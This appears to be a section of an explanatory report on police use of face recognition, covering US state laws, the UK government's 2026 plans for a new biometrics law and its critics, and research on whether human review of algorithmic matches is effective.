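No federal law settles how police may use face recognition, and state laws vary widely. By the end of 2024, 15 states had limited police use, according to CaraComp. Seven barred police from using a match as the sole basis for an arrest, and Montana and Utah required warrants. Officers in states without such laws must still follow the Constitution, but may have no specific instructions about what to check before asking for a warrant.

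### What Britain plans to change

Britain has no law specifically on police face recognition, so police rely on general powers, data protection and equality law, and official guidance. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live cameras unlawfully. Officers had too much freedom to choose whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, and the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased. When the police pointed out that a person checked matches, the judges replied that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying others.

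On 4 November 2026 the UK government published its plans for a new law, after a consultation that closed in February. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promises specific powers and duties for police and other public bodies, along with one independent body to enforce standards. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the planned Police Reform Bill would cover England and Wales.

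The Home Office's clearest promise is that police would have to use technology that has been independently and rigorously tested for bias by age, gender and race. Its announcement gives no threshold or maximum error rate. The only mention of human review comes from a supporter, the former counter-terrorism chief Neil Basu, who refers to a real police officer making the final decision.

The results of a bias test apply only to the settings tested. In NPL's test of the Corsight software, with a watchlist of 18,000 images, the result changed from fair to unfair when the threshold fell from 55 to 50. techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use* reports the consultation's assurance that NPL had found no statistically significant differences between groups "at current police settings". A force could keep the tested software but change its settings, so the new code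 could require forces to publish their thresholds and repeat the test before lowering one.

The government also wants police to use face recognition only when they believe wanted people could be present. If officers follow this properly, a larger share of the people who pass the camera will be on the watchlist, so a larger share of the alerts will be right. But wanted people could be present on almost any busy street, so the condition is easy to meet. A rule requiring forces to explain why they expected particular people on a particular day would be harder to satisfy without evidence.

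In extreme cases, the proposed watchdog could ask a court to stop a police force from using the technology. Ministers would develop a legally binding code of practice for police with the watchdog, and a separate one for businesses, including shops. The replacement software for searching police photographs would reach forces from 2027, later than the government originally planned.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed these plans on 17 November but found that they lacked detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks who will decide whether a technology works well enough, how national standards will emerge and whether the watchdog will have enough money. He had seen forces use live cameras in different ways. Until someone answers these questions, "rigorous testing" could mean a demanding field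 trial or a quick test on sharp photographs.

Webster had been firmer about human review before the government announced its plans. In a response to the consultation quoted by The Stack, he warned against reducing policing to "the automated execution of algorithmic outputs" and wanted human judgment to remain authoritative. In *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*, Webster (2026) also called for a meaningful regulatory regime. A law could much more easily require an officer to be present than require that officer to exercise judgment.

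Other organisations disagreed about whether Britain should follow the EU AI Act. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* favours a model inspired by the Act. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* warns against this, calling the Act's safeguards vague at best and easy to get around at worst. The exceptions to the two-person rule give Statewatch some support, although even a ban with exceptions restricts live cameras more than Britain does now. The ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) supports responsible police use but wants data protection law to remain central, so police forces will probably still answer to more than one regulator.

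### Can a human check make a bad system look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. Some of the policies restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them, because they defer to bad advice from algorithms, override good advice and struggle to tell the two apart.

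Green is more concerned that, once a government adopts the rule, officials can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person checking it, and blame that person when something goes wrong. The company that built the system and the managers who bought it then face less pressure to fix it. The Home Office defended itself this way when it admitted that its face recognition software was biased but pointed to the police's checks.

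NPL's figures for the Cognitec software show how this could make results worse. Suppose police run 1,000 searches at a threshold of 0.85, half of them for people in the gallery, and nobody reviews the results. The software finds 487 of the right people and returns a false match in one search. Now suppose the police lower the threshold to 0.75 because they expect a reviewer to catch the mistakes. If the reviewer accepts 90% of true matches and 30% of false ones, about 448 right people and 20 false matches remain.

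But the lower threshold causes the extra false matches in this example. If the police had kept 0.85 and added the same reviewer, they would have had about 438 correct matches and one false match in about every 3,000 searches. Supporters of human review can fairly reply that Green's argument is about a bad use of it. A law could address this part of the criticism by forbidding police forces to lower a threshold merely because somebody will check the results.

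Green's evidence also applies much better to reviewers who only compare faces than to officers who look for new information, because those officers don't need to judge how well the software works. Green's criticism is therefore strong against the EU's two-person check but considerably weaker against Indiana's law.

Some researchers accept Green's evidence but try to improve the rules. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue that overseers need the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. A tired reviewer who sees only two cropped faces and can't stop an arrest would not meet several of these requirements. The list helps identify useless checks, but it doesn't show how many mistakes a good check will catch.

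In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux assumes that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He borrows safeguards from democratic government, such as limited terms, collective decisions and transparency. A police force could, for example, rotate its reviewers and let outsiders inspect their decisions. This costs money, and rotation could remove the few people who are exceptionally good at the job.

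Green proposes that before using a system, an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. An agency can't measure how people use a system it hasn't yet adopted, but a trial can supply much of the evidence if reviewers check a mixture of real and planted matches and nobody makes an arrest because of the results. NPL's tests of the British software left out the operators' checks, so they couldn't meet Green's standard.
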